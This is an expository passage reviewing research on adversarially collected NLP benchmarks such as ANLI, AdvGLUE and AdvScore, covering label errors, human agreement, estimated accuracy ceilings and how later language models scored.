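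Adversarial training therefore gave no general advantage on new kinds of text in either study, although one found a loss and the other a tie. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting model had already trained on about a million NLI examples. Another 7,000 about ten paragraphs could hardly have changed its accuracy elsewhere by much, whoever wrote them.

### Machine-written questions and live opponents

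People can write only a limited number of adversarial questions, so researchers began training language models to write more. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a generator trained on the Beat the AI questions and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. The generator wrote questions about SQuAD passages, and the researchers used six question answering models to check the answers. They kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer. Otherwise, they replaced the answer with one that at least two models gave, or discarded the question.

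The study then tested four versions of RoBERTa against live crowdworkers on Dynabench. Each worker got one version at random, wrote at least five questions and earned a bonus for each confirmed model error. Because workers aimed their questions at the version they were given, the test was close to the adversarial competition that Bowman and Dahl recommend.

| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on the older RoBERTa set | Live questions that fooled it |
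|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and Beat the AI | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| the same plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| the same plus a further 1.5 million | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the human-written adversarial questions doubled the score on the published test but reduced the live error rate by only about 3 points. Adding machine-written questions raised the published score by another 5 points and halved the live error rate. The two measures mostly moved in the same direction, but the size of a gain on the published test poorly predicted how much harder the model had become to fool. Part of the first gain on the published test probably came from familiarity, because that test came from the same project as the human-written training questions, while the live workers could ask anything.

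The machine-written questions also raised scores on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets. The human-written adversarial questions had already raised average exact match from 49.2 to 53.3 on the six datasets that the contest used for training. These results look more encouraging than those of the randomised study, but the experiments did not compare the adversarial questions with an equal number of extra ordinary ones.

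The same paper includes a more even comparison, in which one generator was trained on ordinary questions and another on adversarial ones, and each produced about 87,600 new questions. RoBERTa scored 33.3 F1 on the older RoBERTa set when trained on the adversarial generator's questions and 22.3 when trained on the ordinary generator's. On SQuAD, the scores were 80.1 with the adversarial generator and 82.6 with the ordinary one. The adversarial generator was trained on more source questions, but the trade-off resembles the one in the randomised study.

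### ANLI compared with other training data

*WANLI* (2022), a study of NLI data, is more favorable to adversarial writing. It tests the effect of replacing part of MultiNLI's training data with all of ANLI's while keeping the total at 393,000 examples. It also introduces a dataset of about 103,000 training examples. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, wrote candidate examples in the style of groups of MultiNLI ones. A filter kept those on which a trained model's predictions had varied most during training, and people then labelled and occasionally revised them. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy after training on each dataset. "Diagnostics" is a hand-made set that covers many linguistic problems, and "BIG-Bench" combines four smaller tests of entailment.

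| Training data | ANLI | HANS | Diagnostics | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 32.4 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
| MultiNLI, part replaced by ANLI | 54.6 | 79.9 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| ANLI only | 55.2 | 80.6 | 65.7 | 77.1 |
| WANLI only | 41.1 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Replacing part of MultiNLI with ANLI improved results on most of the outside tests, so adversarially collected data can help a model on other tests without increasing the amount of training. This does not prove that adversarial collection caused the improvement, because ANLI also has longer passages and different sources, and the added variety might have helped by itself. In addition, most of ANLI's training examples had not fooled the model, which makes them more like the random adversarial questions in Kaushik and colleagues' study than the questions there that fooled the model.

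In the last two rows of the table, the model trained on ANLI scored 14 points higher on ANLI's own test than the model trained on WANLI, but 7 to 9 points lower on the other three tests. A developer who used ANLI to choose between the two models would pick the one that did worse on every other test.

For some uses, training on many kinds of text may help more than training on difficult examples. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, had language models write about 670,000 training examples in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. They tested models on 11 unfamiliar datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. A small model did about 7% better after training on the new data than after training on the best of MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI, and a much larger model did about 2% better.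 The new dataset was four times as large as ANLI, so its size may explain some of the advantage.

### Hard examples for large language models

Choosing training examples by a model's mistakes is still a problem with much larger models. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 10,000 SNLI examples. They then replaced up to 500 examples per label with others that the fine-tuned model had misclassified. This method is closer to adversarial filtering than to Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

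The replacement did not improve accuracy. The average on six difficult outside tests, including ANLI's three rounds, went from 59.6% to 59.4%, and on easier outside tests it fell from 79.6% to 78.6%. When the researchers read 50 of the misclassified examples, they disagreed with the official label on 54% of them, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI examples.

Choosing examples that the model was unsure about worked better. The researchers disagreed with only 24% of those labels. Accuracy on the difficult tests rose to 61.1%, and the gain was statistically significant when they repeated the training 20 times. Selecting by mistakes had also found a third of these examples. Stacey and colleagues suggest that selecting by uncertainty keeps much of the useful difficulty while avoiding many of the bad labels.

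They also had GPT-4o-mini write new training examples. Short, simple examples raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the easier tests but lowered it by 0.8 points on the difficult tests. Longer examples, whose hypotheses depended on several parts of the premise, raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the easier tests and 1.3 points on the difficult ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved on both kinds of test when trained on longer examples it wrote itself. After training on GPT-4o-mini's longer examples, Cohere's Command R improved on the easier tests but lost 1.2 points on the difficult ones.

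## Human agreement and label errors

Stacey and colleagues disagreed with more than half of the official labels on the SNLI examples their model had misclassified. This could happen even if SNLI's workers were not unusually careless, because an example counts as a model failure when the model is right and the official label is wrong. Any procedure that collects model failures therefore also collects labeling errors.

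### How a small error rate grows

Suppose people write 1,000 candidate examples and give 2% of them the wrong label. The adversary model is right on 90% of the 980 correctly labelled examples, so it fails on 98. If it also answers all 20 mislabelled examples correctly, its answers differ from the official labels and count as 20 more failures. Keeping only the failures leaves 118 examples, of which 17% have wrong labels.

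In general, if a share e of the candidates have wrong labels and the model is right on a share a of the sound ones, the share of wrong labels among its failures is at most

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The real share of labelling errors among a model's apparent failures is usually a little lower than the formula gives, because the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer. The share rises with a stronger adversary. If the model were right on 98% of the sound examples, about half of its apparent failures would be labelling errors. Stacey and colleagues disagreed with 4% of ordinary SNLI labels. For that rate and a model that is right on 96% of sound examples, the formula gives 51%, close to the 54% they found among misclassified examples.

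Checking by other people can remove most of these label errors. ANLI required two verifiers to agree with the writer, and used a third when the first two disagreed. If each verifier independently accepts a label with probability q, the example survives with probability q²(3 − 2q). Suppose verifiers accept 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. About 95 of the 98 correctly labelled failures survive, but only two of the 20 mislabelled ones do, which brings the error rate back to about 2%.

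Verifiers' errors may not be independent of the writer's, because a hypothesis that misled its writer may mislead other people in the same way. If verifiers accept half of the wrong labels, ten of the 20 remain and the error rate is still nearly 10%. Verification is therefore good at removing slips but much worse at removing misreadings that many people share.

A 2% starting rate is also optimistic for adversarial writing. In ANLI, about 11% of all hypotheses in round 1 and 9% in each later round were apparent model errors that the verifiers did not confirm. Some of the writers' labels for these hypotheses were probably right, but the count leaves out wrong labels that the model agreed with.

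### What checking achieved for ANLI

In an appendix, Nie and colleagues report that verifiers agreed with the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in ANLI's rounds 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding figures are 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. ANLI's labels look no more disputed than those of the older datasets, although its agreement figures, like its kappa values, appear to cover only items that had passed the check.

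At least one of the first two verifiers agreed with the writer's label on every such item. For average agreement to be about 85%, the other must have disagreed on 28%, 31% and 32% of the items in the three rounds, respectively. The kappa values in the same appendix imply the same percentages.

These votes overstate how well a new worker would do, because items with two dissenters never reached the test. If all the test items were equally easy to judge, the share with a dissenter would be 2(1 − q) / (3 − 2q), where q is the chance that a worker matches the official label. Solving for q gives about 81%, 78% and 76%, and the average would be lower if some items were harder to judge than others. So an ordinary crowdworker would probably match the official label on fewer than four items in five, assuming the team chose test items at random from the confirmed errors.

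That is only an inference from the voting rule. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues report human accuracy on the finished test, and measurements by others are hard to find.

A hurried worker may disagree with a correct label, so an expert's judgement is more useful for finding bad labels. In the original linguistic analysis, an expert flagged 3% to 4% of items as ambiguous or debatable. In the later, fuller analysis, the expert disagreed with the official label on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of items in the three rounds, and thought more than one label was reasonable for another 2.8%, 4.0% and 7.6%.

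Some of the official labels are plainly wrong. One passage gives the date of Albert Levitt's death as 18 June 1968, and the hypothesis gives it as the summer of 1978. The label is neutral, although the dates contradict each other. Another item is ambiguous. Its hypothesis is that a 2012 television film of *Henry V* is "7 years old this year", which depends on when the hypothesis was written and when the film was first broadcast.

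Over the rounds, wrong labels became slightly rarer, but ambiguous items nearly tripled. Writers may have turned to borderline cases because the adversary was stronger, but round 3 also added fiction, news and speech, where more is a matter of opinion. The share of items that depend on debatable judgements rose from 3.1% to 10.8%.

The expert's flags are uncertain. A second expert tagged about 200 of the items, and the two agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an item had a wrong label. Because nearly all items have no such flag, high agreement is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.02. Together, these figures imply that about 11 items had an error flag from only one expert and none had a flag from both. For ambiguity, kappa was 0.19, which implies about 16 flagged items, only two of them flagged by both experts.

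### Which inferences stayed hard

If flawed labels explained most of ANLI's difficulty, models would do badly mainly on flawed items. They did badly on everything. Williams and colleagues calculated the average probability that the round 3 adversary gave to the official label:

| Type of item | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Basic | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
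| Reference | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Tricky | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Imperfect | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

"Imperfect" items include those with spelling mistakes or a lot of foreign text in the passage, as well as those with wrong or ambiguous labels. They have the lowest overall figure, mostly because of round 2, but make up only about 14% of the data.

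Williams and colleagues found that reference was the hardest type across all the models they tested, followed by tricky inferences and reasoning from outside facts. Among the narrower types, models had particular trouble with wordplay, counting things mentioned in a passage, and hypotheses that assume a list is complete. Among the reasoning examples, the round 3 adversary did best on events that were simply likely and worst on debatable ones, where people might also disagree.

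Numerical items look easy in the overall column partly because most of them come from rounds 1 and 2, whose training data this model had seen. In round 3, where writers were trying to fool it, numerical items have the lowest figure of all.

### When people really disagree

A split vote can mean that someone was careless or that the sentence has two fair readings. A hundred votes can distinguish these, but a few cannot. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 1,514 examples from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, all of which had won their original label by three votes to two. It also contains all 1,532 examples in the development set of αNLI, a separate task in which people choose the more likely explanation of how a story got from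 its beginning to its end. It does not include ANLI.

Workers had to pass a test of easy examples, and the researchers kept mixing in examples with clear answers to catch inattention. Accuracy on those settled at around 92%. Workers still split evenly on some examples, which occasional slips at that rate cannot explain. In one SNLI example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises. When asked whether the person "is falling to safety with the parachute", 50 workers chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

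In other cases, nearly all the new votes went against the old label. SNLI labels "A woman is listening to music" as entailed by a description of a woman wearing headphones, but 93 of 100 workers called it neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the relabelled SNLI examples, 32% of the MultiNLI ones and 11% of the αNLI ones. Those changes affect about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MultiNLI one, not counting any that relabelling the remaining examples might produce.

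Nie, Zhou and Bansal then sorted the examples by the entropy of the votes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of workers who chose label i. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes divide evenly. The accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models fell from about 90% on the examples with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the mistakes that the models had in common were on disputed examples. A procedure that selects shared failures from an existing dataset will therefore select disputes as well, as happened when Phang and colleagues filtered MultiNLI and SNLI.

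Disputed labels can also make a model look as good as people. On the MultiNLI examples, RoBERTa-Large matched the old labels 67% of the time, and the majority vote of a new group of 100 people, measured on a sample, matched them 66%. Against the new labels, the people scored 86% and RoBERTa 64%, a gap of more than 20 points that doesn't appear when only the old labels are used.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal recommend scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to study disagreement among annotators, as in *SHALA-LLM* (2026). ANLI has too few votes per item for this kind of scoring. ANLI's writers could also invent new examples instead of reusing ones that annotators had already disagreed on, so ChaosNLI's rates of changed labels should not be applied directly to ANLI.

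### What the writers reported

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, described writing 100 adversarial questions themselves on Dynabench, against a fixed question answering model, for a workshop competition. All three were language specialists, two of them at the software company Explosion.

Dynabench credited the question writers with fooling the model 45 times. They also counted ten real errors that the platform missed, and two false successes caused by their own mistakes in marking answers. The platform missed errors mainly because of its 40% F1 threshold, which Beat the AI also used. For example, when asked what a producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The right answer was a sequel to it, but the words overlapped enough for the model to win.

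The writers noticed that the model preferred short answers and exploited this by asking for the "full location" of a television plot. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean" and lost, because the writers had marked "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". It is debatable whether this is a failure of reading. A verifier could honestly approve the longer answer, and the item would then test how much text the model copies.

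A writer working alone needed about 26 minutes per success, compared with an average of three to six minutes for a verified ANLI example. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. The writers' predictions of which questions would fool the model correlated only weakly to moderately with each other. The writers considered many of their successful questions unnatural and probably unhelpful for real applications, and suggested that platforms score naturalness. Three people and 100 questions are too few to estimate rates reliably, but problems with the scoring rule could affect any project that uses it.

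Writing harder examples may lower annotator agreement even when no model selects them. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write NLI examples without an adversary model. They divided 121 workers into three groups, and 99 took part. One group wrote ordinary examples for five weekly rounds. For the other two, linguists studied each round's data, banned words that gave away the label, and offered small bonuses for challenges such as using none of the premise's main words. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

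Validators agreed less on examples written under the linguists' constraints. Kappa was 0.71 for ordinary writing and 0.64 and 0.63 for the two constrained groups, and the share of examples that passed validation fell from 93.7% to 89.8% and 91.4%. Parrish and colleagues nonetheless judged the examples equally free of wrong labels and typing errors, and think agreement fell because the examples were harder to validate. That is plausible, but a modest rise in ambiguity would also lower agreement.

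The constrained examples were harder for models too. By the last round, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored 87% on the ordinary examples, 82% on the linguists' version without the chatroom and 84% on the version with it. Scores for the group without the chatroom were already two points below the ordinary group's before the linguists intervened, so the constraints explain only part of the five-point gap. Training on the constrained data did not measurably improve performance on MultiNLI's mismatched set or on ANLI.

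In an exit survey, 85% and 88% of the workers in the two linguist-led groups said the task was more enjoyable than usual online work, compared with 68% in the ordinary group. More than half said they would have attempted more challenges for better pay. The linguists' time raised the cost per example by 31% without the chatroom and 59% with it. The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data.

### AdvScore: hard for models, easy for people

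A low model score cannot distinguish a good adversarial question from a broken one. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore that uses human answers to tell them apart. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The probability that someone with skill β answers a question correctly is

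p = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the question's difficulty and γ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. People and models are measured on the same skill scale. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, so skill hardly helps and γ is close to zero. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is difficult but clear, so γ is higher.

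For each question, Sung and colleagues calculate three quantities:

- μ, the probability of success for a typical above-average person minus that for a typical above-average model
- δ, the average spread in the predicted success of the most skilled people, meant as a penalty for ambiguity
- κ, a bonus for discrimination, which simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ)

They combine them as

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

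and average the result over the dataset. Suppose a question has γ = 1 and θ = 0, and the typical skills are 1 for people and 0 for models. People then succeed 73% of the time and models 50%, so μ is 0.23 and κ is 0.63. With δ = 0.05, the score is 0.36. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

The ambiguity penalty is weaker than it appears. The spread δ cannot exceed 0.5, so the penalty removes at most a third of a positive score. A question with γ near zero also gives every expert a predicted success rate near 50%, which makes δ almost zero. The Georgia question would still score badly, but only because people and models would have nearly the same predicted success rate.

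Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four datasets, none of which was ANLI. They used ten models and, according to their abstract, 9,347 human responses.

| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

TrickMe is the set of quiz questions from *Trick Me If You Can*. FM2 contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. AdvQA is the team's own set. Trivia writers produced 399 questions for it in spring 2023 while watching several models, and editors and expert players then removed poor ones, leaving 182.

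The researchers recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score was highest at first but fell sharply. Scores for FM2 and Bamboogle have been negative since 2022, which means their questions are now easier on average for models than for people. AdvQA's score fell least, even though its writers had worked against older models such as T5 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

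How easy a question is for people also depends on who answers it. One crowdworker answered "No idea" to the Bamboogle question "Who directed the highest grossing film?" A model can outscore people on such questions by knowing more facts, without reading any better. This matters less for ANLI, which supplies a passage with each question, but a fair AdvScore for ANLI would still need many more human answers than its verifiers gave.

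### How high could a perfect reader score on ANLI?

The best basis for estimating a perfect reader's score is the expert's review of the development sets, which went through the same checks as the test sets. If the reader is marked wrong on every mislabeled item, the score depends on how often the reader's answers to ambiguous items match the official ones. The table is based on the assumption that no item is both mislabeled and ambiguous.

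| Ambiguous items matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Half | 95.3% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| None | 93.9% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 92.4% |

The ceiling is therefore most likely about 95%, within a range of 92% to 97%. The disagreement between the two experts widens this range. The ceiling would be about 86% if every item either expert flagged were lost, and about 99% if only the items both flagged were lost.

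ChaosNLI, which relabeled disputed SNLI and MultiNLI examples, allows a rough check. If the labels of ANLI items with a dissenting verifier changed as often as the labels of those examples did, 7% to 10% of all ANLI labels would change, which would limit accuracy to 90% to 93%. The true share of changed labels could be lower, because the labels of those ANLI items had three of four votes, counting the writer's, rather than three of five.

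When a new model scores near the ceiling, its errors again select for items with bad labels. A model that scores 90% on round 3 makes 120 errors on 1,200 items. At the expert's rates, about 118 of the 1,200 items have a wrong or ambiguous label, so it is possible that hardly any of the model's errors are failures of understanding.

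## How later models scored

Published ANLI scores remain well short of the estimated ceiling of about 95%, but most come from models much weaker than the best now available. Some researchers got their scores by fine-tuning a model on ANLI's training set, which teaches it the habits of ANLI's writers as well as inference. Others described the task in a prompt with a few solved examples (few-shot), one (one-shot) or none (zero-shot). A fine-tuned model and a prompted one can therefore get the same score for different reasons.

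### ANLI since 2019

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, 50 solved examples in its prompt. GPT-3 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on rounds 1 and 2, and 40.2% on round 3. RoBERTa, which is several hundred times smaller, had scored much higher on round 1 after fine-tuning.

The next gains came from instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced Google's FLAN model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. For the ANLI test, they left every NLI dataset out of FLAN's training, and the model still scored well above chance on all three rounds. Google's larger PaLM model scored higher in 2022 with a one-shot prompt, and the *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores of 63% to 73% for PaLM 2.

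ST-MoE (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) made the largest jump among fine-tuned models, scoring about 75% on round 3, where the best earlier result was ALBERT's 53.4%. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. A much smaller DeBERTa model that Moritz Laurer released in 2022, trained on ANLI and four other NLI datasets, scored 70.2% across all rounds and 64% on round 3.

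Two papers add results for small models in Alibaba's Qwen series. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot scores on round 2. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with 0.8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning.

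| Year | Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Few-shot | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |
| 2021 | FLAN | Zero-shot | 47.7 | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | PaLM | One-shot | 52.6 | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| 2023 | PaLM 2, largest version | One-shot | 73.1 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| 2026 | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Zero-shot | | 54.0 | |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | Zero-shot | 33 | 33 | 33 |
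| 2022 | ST-MoE | Fine-tuned | | | about 75 |
| 2022 | DeBERTa, large | Fine-tuned | | | 64 |
| 2026 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |

The years are those of the publications.

All four of the older prompted models did better on round 3 than on round 2, whereas most fine-tuned models did better on round 2. The hardest round evidently depends on the model and its training. Round 3's news and fiction may suit a model trained on a large part of the web better than one fine-tuned mainly on captions and encyclopedia articles.

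ANLI scores by round for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, mostly because of which tests developers choose to report. Their absence is not evidence that ANLI is still difficult for those models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) was the last broad check on models close to the leading ones. It evaluated six models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with up to 405 billion parameters, on five NLI tests, including ANLI. The tests separated larger models from smaller ones and better models from worse ones, and not all of the tests were saturated.

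### How much a difference means

With n test items and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 75%, the 95% margin of sampling error is 2.7 points either way on 1,000 items, 2.5 points on round 3's 1,200 items, and 1.5 points on all 3,200 items. GPT-3's 36.8% on round 1 is only just distinguishable from guessing, but its 40.2% on round 3 is clearly better than guessing. The margin is wider when comparing two models, because both scores are uncertain.

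The Qwen3 scores are probably less precise. Liu and colleagues list 35.0%, 39.5%, 41.5%, 49.5% and 54.0% for models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These scores and the same models' accuracies on several other tests are all whole or half percentage points, which suggests that the researchers used only 200 items from each test. If so, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The overall rise with model size would still be convincing, but the 4.5-point gap between the two largest models could be due to chance.

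How a model is trained can affect its score more than sampling error does. When Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of RoBERTa, it scored 58.0%, 35.9% and 35.7% on the three rounds, 9 to 16 points below the original paper's scores for the same network. The original training data also included MultiNLI and FEVER, which may explain some of the gap, and the newer result comes from a single training run. A five-point difference between papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

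### How long each round lasted

Any answer depends on whether the model trained on ANLI.

| Milestone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above chance, fine-tuned on ANLI | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Clearly above chance, prompted | 2021 | 2021 | 2020 |
| 70%, fine-tuned on ANLI | 2019 | probably 2022 | 2022 |
| 70%, prompted | 2023 | after 2023 or unreported | after 2023 or unreported |
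| About 95% | no known report | no known report | no known report |

A fine-tuned RoBERTa already passed 70% on round 1 in the paper that introduced the dataset. Models took a little over two years to reach that level on round 3, with ST-MoE. The date for round 2 is inferred from that result. ST-MoE probably passed 70% on round 2 too, because fine-tuned models nearly always do at least as well on it as on round 3.

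ANLI lasted well compared with SuperGLUE, which the best systems mastered in less than two years. But it may seem to have lasted longer than it did, because researchers had moved on to other tests by the time models could plausibly have come near the maximum score. Published scores therefore cannot show when ANLI stopped being useful.

### The old adversaries still do worst on their own rounds

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model provides another check on whether ANLI was unusually hard for the models used to build it, because it wasn't one of them and its design and pretraining differ greatly from those of BERT and RoBERTa. Boufouss and colleagues also trained a second version without the original text. Its only input was triples such as "girl, AtLocation, park" and some related facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Other models produced the triples by breaking each sentence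 into simple statements and converting them.

The table gives each version's lead, in points, over the BERT and RoBERTa scores that Nie and colleagues published.

| Comparison | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with text, over BERT | +13.0 | +8.9 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3.5 with text, over RoBERTa | −3.4 | +8.3 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5 with triples only, over BERT | +0.2 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
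| Qwen3.5 with triples only, over RoBERTa | −16.2 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

When given the text, Qwen3.5 scored slightly below RoBERTa on round 1, which was aimed at BERT, though the difference was within the margin of error. It scored far above RoBERTa on the other two rounds, which were aimed at RoBERTa. The models were trained on different data, so the exact size of each lead means little, but that difference would not obviously favor Qwen3.5 only on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa.

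The result for the version without text is more striking because its triples discard much of what ANLI's questions depend on. For example, "since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple, and phrases such as "at least three" have no proper equivalent. Boufouss and colleagues emphasise that this system matches the published RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. But it trails RoBERTa by 16 points on round 1, so a better explanation is that RoBERTa's published scores on the later rounds are easy to match. The system scores about the same as BERT on every round.

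The Qwen model scored 9 to 14 points lower on ANLI without the text than with it, but only 1.9 points lower on SNLI. Adding about 600,000 training examples from MultiNLI and FEVER raised the text-free system's ANLI average by just 0.6 points. ANLI's harder items therefore depend on details such as dates, numbers and qualifying clauses, and a model does better when it can read them.

Before it trained on ANLI, the text-free system had trained only on SNLI. At that stage it scored 28.5% on round 1, significantly below chance, and about 33% on the other two rounds. The round 1 adversary, BERT, had also trained on SNLI, along with MultiNLI. Patterns learned from SNLI can apparently still cause a 2026 model to make the errors that writers found in 2019, even with a different network and form of input. This suggests that some of the weaknesses ANLI recorded come more from the training data than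 from BERT.

### Training on the test's relatives

Developers have also trained general-purpose models on ANLI's training set. The original FLAN experiments held it out when testing NLI, but the full collection included it. Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, trained the widely used Flan-T5 models and Flan-PaLM on an expanded collection that still included the NLI datasets. Prompting those models without examples is therefore not a true zero-shot test, because they were trained on well over 100,000 ANLI examples, many from the same writers as the test items. Later developers reused the collection, so an instruction-tuned model from almost any source may also have been trained on some of ANLI.

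That training is legitimate, but it changes what the score means, just as openly fine-tuning on ANLI does. Learning the test items themselves would be worse, but the search of OLMo's pretraining data found very few of the longer hypotheses. A model that has memorised a Wikipedia passage must also still work out whether a hypothesis about it is true.

The small models also show little sign of memorised answers. GPT-2, released before ANLI existed, scores 34.4% on round 2 in Liu and colleagues' zero-shot test. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained after ANLI had been public for years, scores 35.0%. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was at chance on every round before fine-tuning. These results are only weak evidence that larger models haven't memorised answers, because larger models memorise more. A model may also have memorised an item but be unable to use it when the prompt format differs.

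Even while AdvGLUE's test labels were hidden, a model that had memorised the original GLUE example might recognise it despite a typo and give the right label without using the rest of the text.

### AdvGLUE and newer models

When Wang, Xu and colleagues published AdvGLUE in 2021, the best model averaged about 61%. Two 2023 studies tested models that could do the tasks from a prompt.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, used AdvGLUE's small public development set. They report an "attack success rate", which here is simply the share of attacked items that a model got wrong:

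| Task | Items | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9% | 44.6% | 66.9% |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0% | 55.1% | 39.7% |
| MultiNLI | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% | 64.5% |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% | 46.6% |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% | 60.5% |

ChatGPT made fewer errors than text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, on every task, but it still got about 30% of the items wrong on average. The test sets are tiny, so ChatGPT's QQP figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the labels had been public since 2021. The broad ordering of the models is still clear.

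*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad study by a group that included AdvGLUE's developers, reports average AdvGLUE scores of 67.4% for GPT-3.5 and 78.2% for GPT-4. The previous best score on the leaderboard was 65.8%. On ordinary versions of the same tasks, the two models scored about 79% and 87%. So within two years of AdvGLUE's release, the drop in score under attack had shrunk from 32 points for DeBERTa in the original paper to about 9 points for GPT-4, which had no special defence.

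Taken by itself, that result would suggest that GPT-4 had become fairly robust to edited text.

### Old attacks and fresh ones on the same model

The *DecodingTrust* team also built new attacks, which directly test that conclusion. They ran five word-level attack programs against three open chat models of the time, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, all developed from Meta's LLaMA. They then gave the resulting items, called AdvGLUE++, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The programs did not use either GPT model's answers, so the items could cause errors only if attacks built against the open models also worked on the GPT models.

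The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the old items and on those built against each open model. MultiNLI appears twice because it has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as its training data and one with different kinds.

| Task | AdvGLUE | Built against Alpaca | Built against Vicuna | Built against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 23.1 | 68.8 | 51.0 |
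| MultiNLI, same kinds of text | 70.0 | 65.7 | 47.4 | 71.4 |
| MultiNLI, different kinds | 68.0 | 61.7 | 31.5 | 61.9 |
| QNLI | 80.2 | 57.5 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| RTE | 88.8 | 48.6 | 45.3 | 51.8 |
| Average | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

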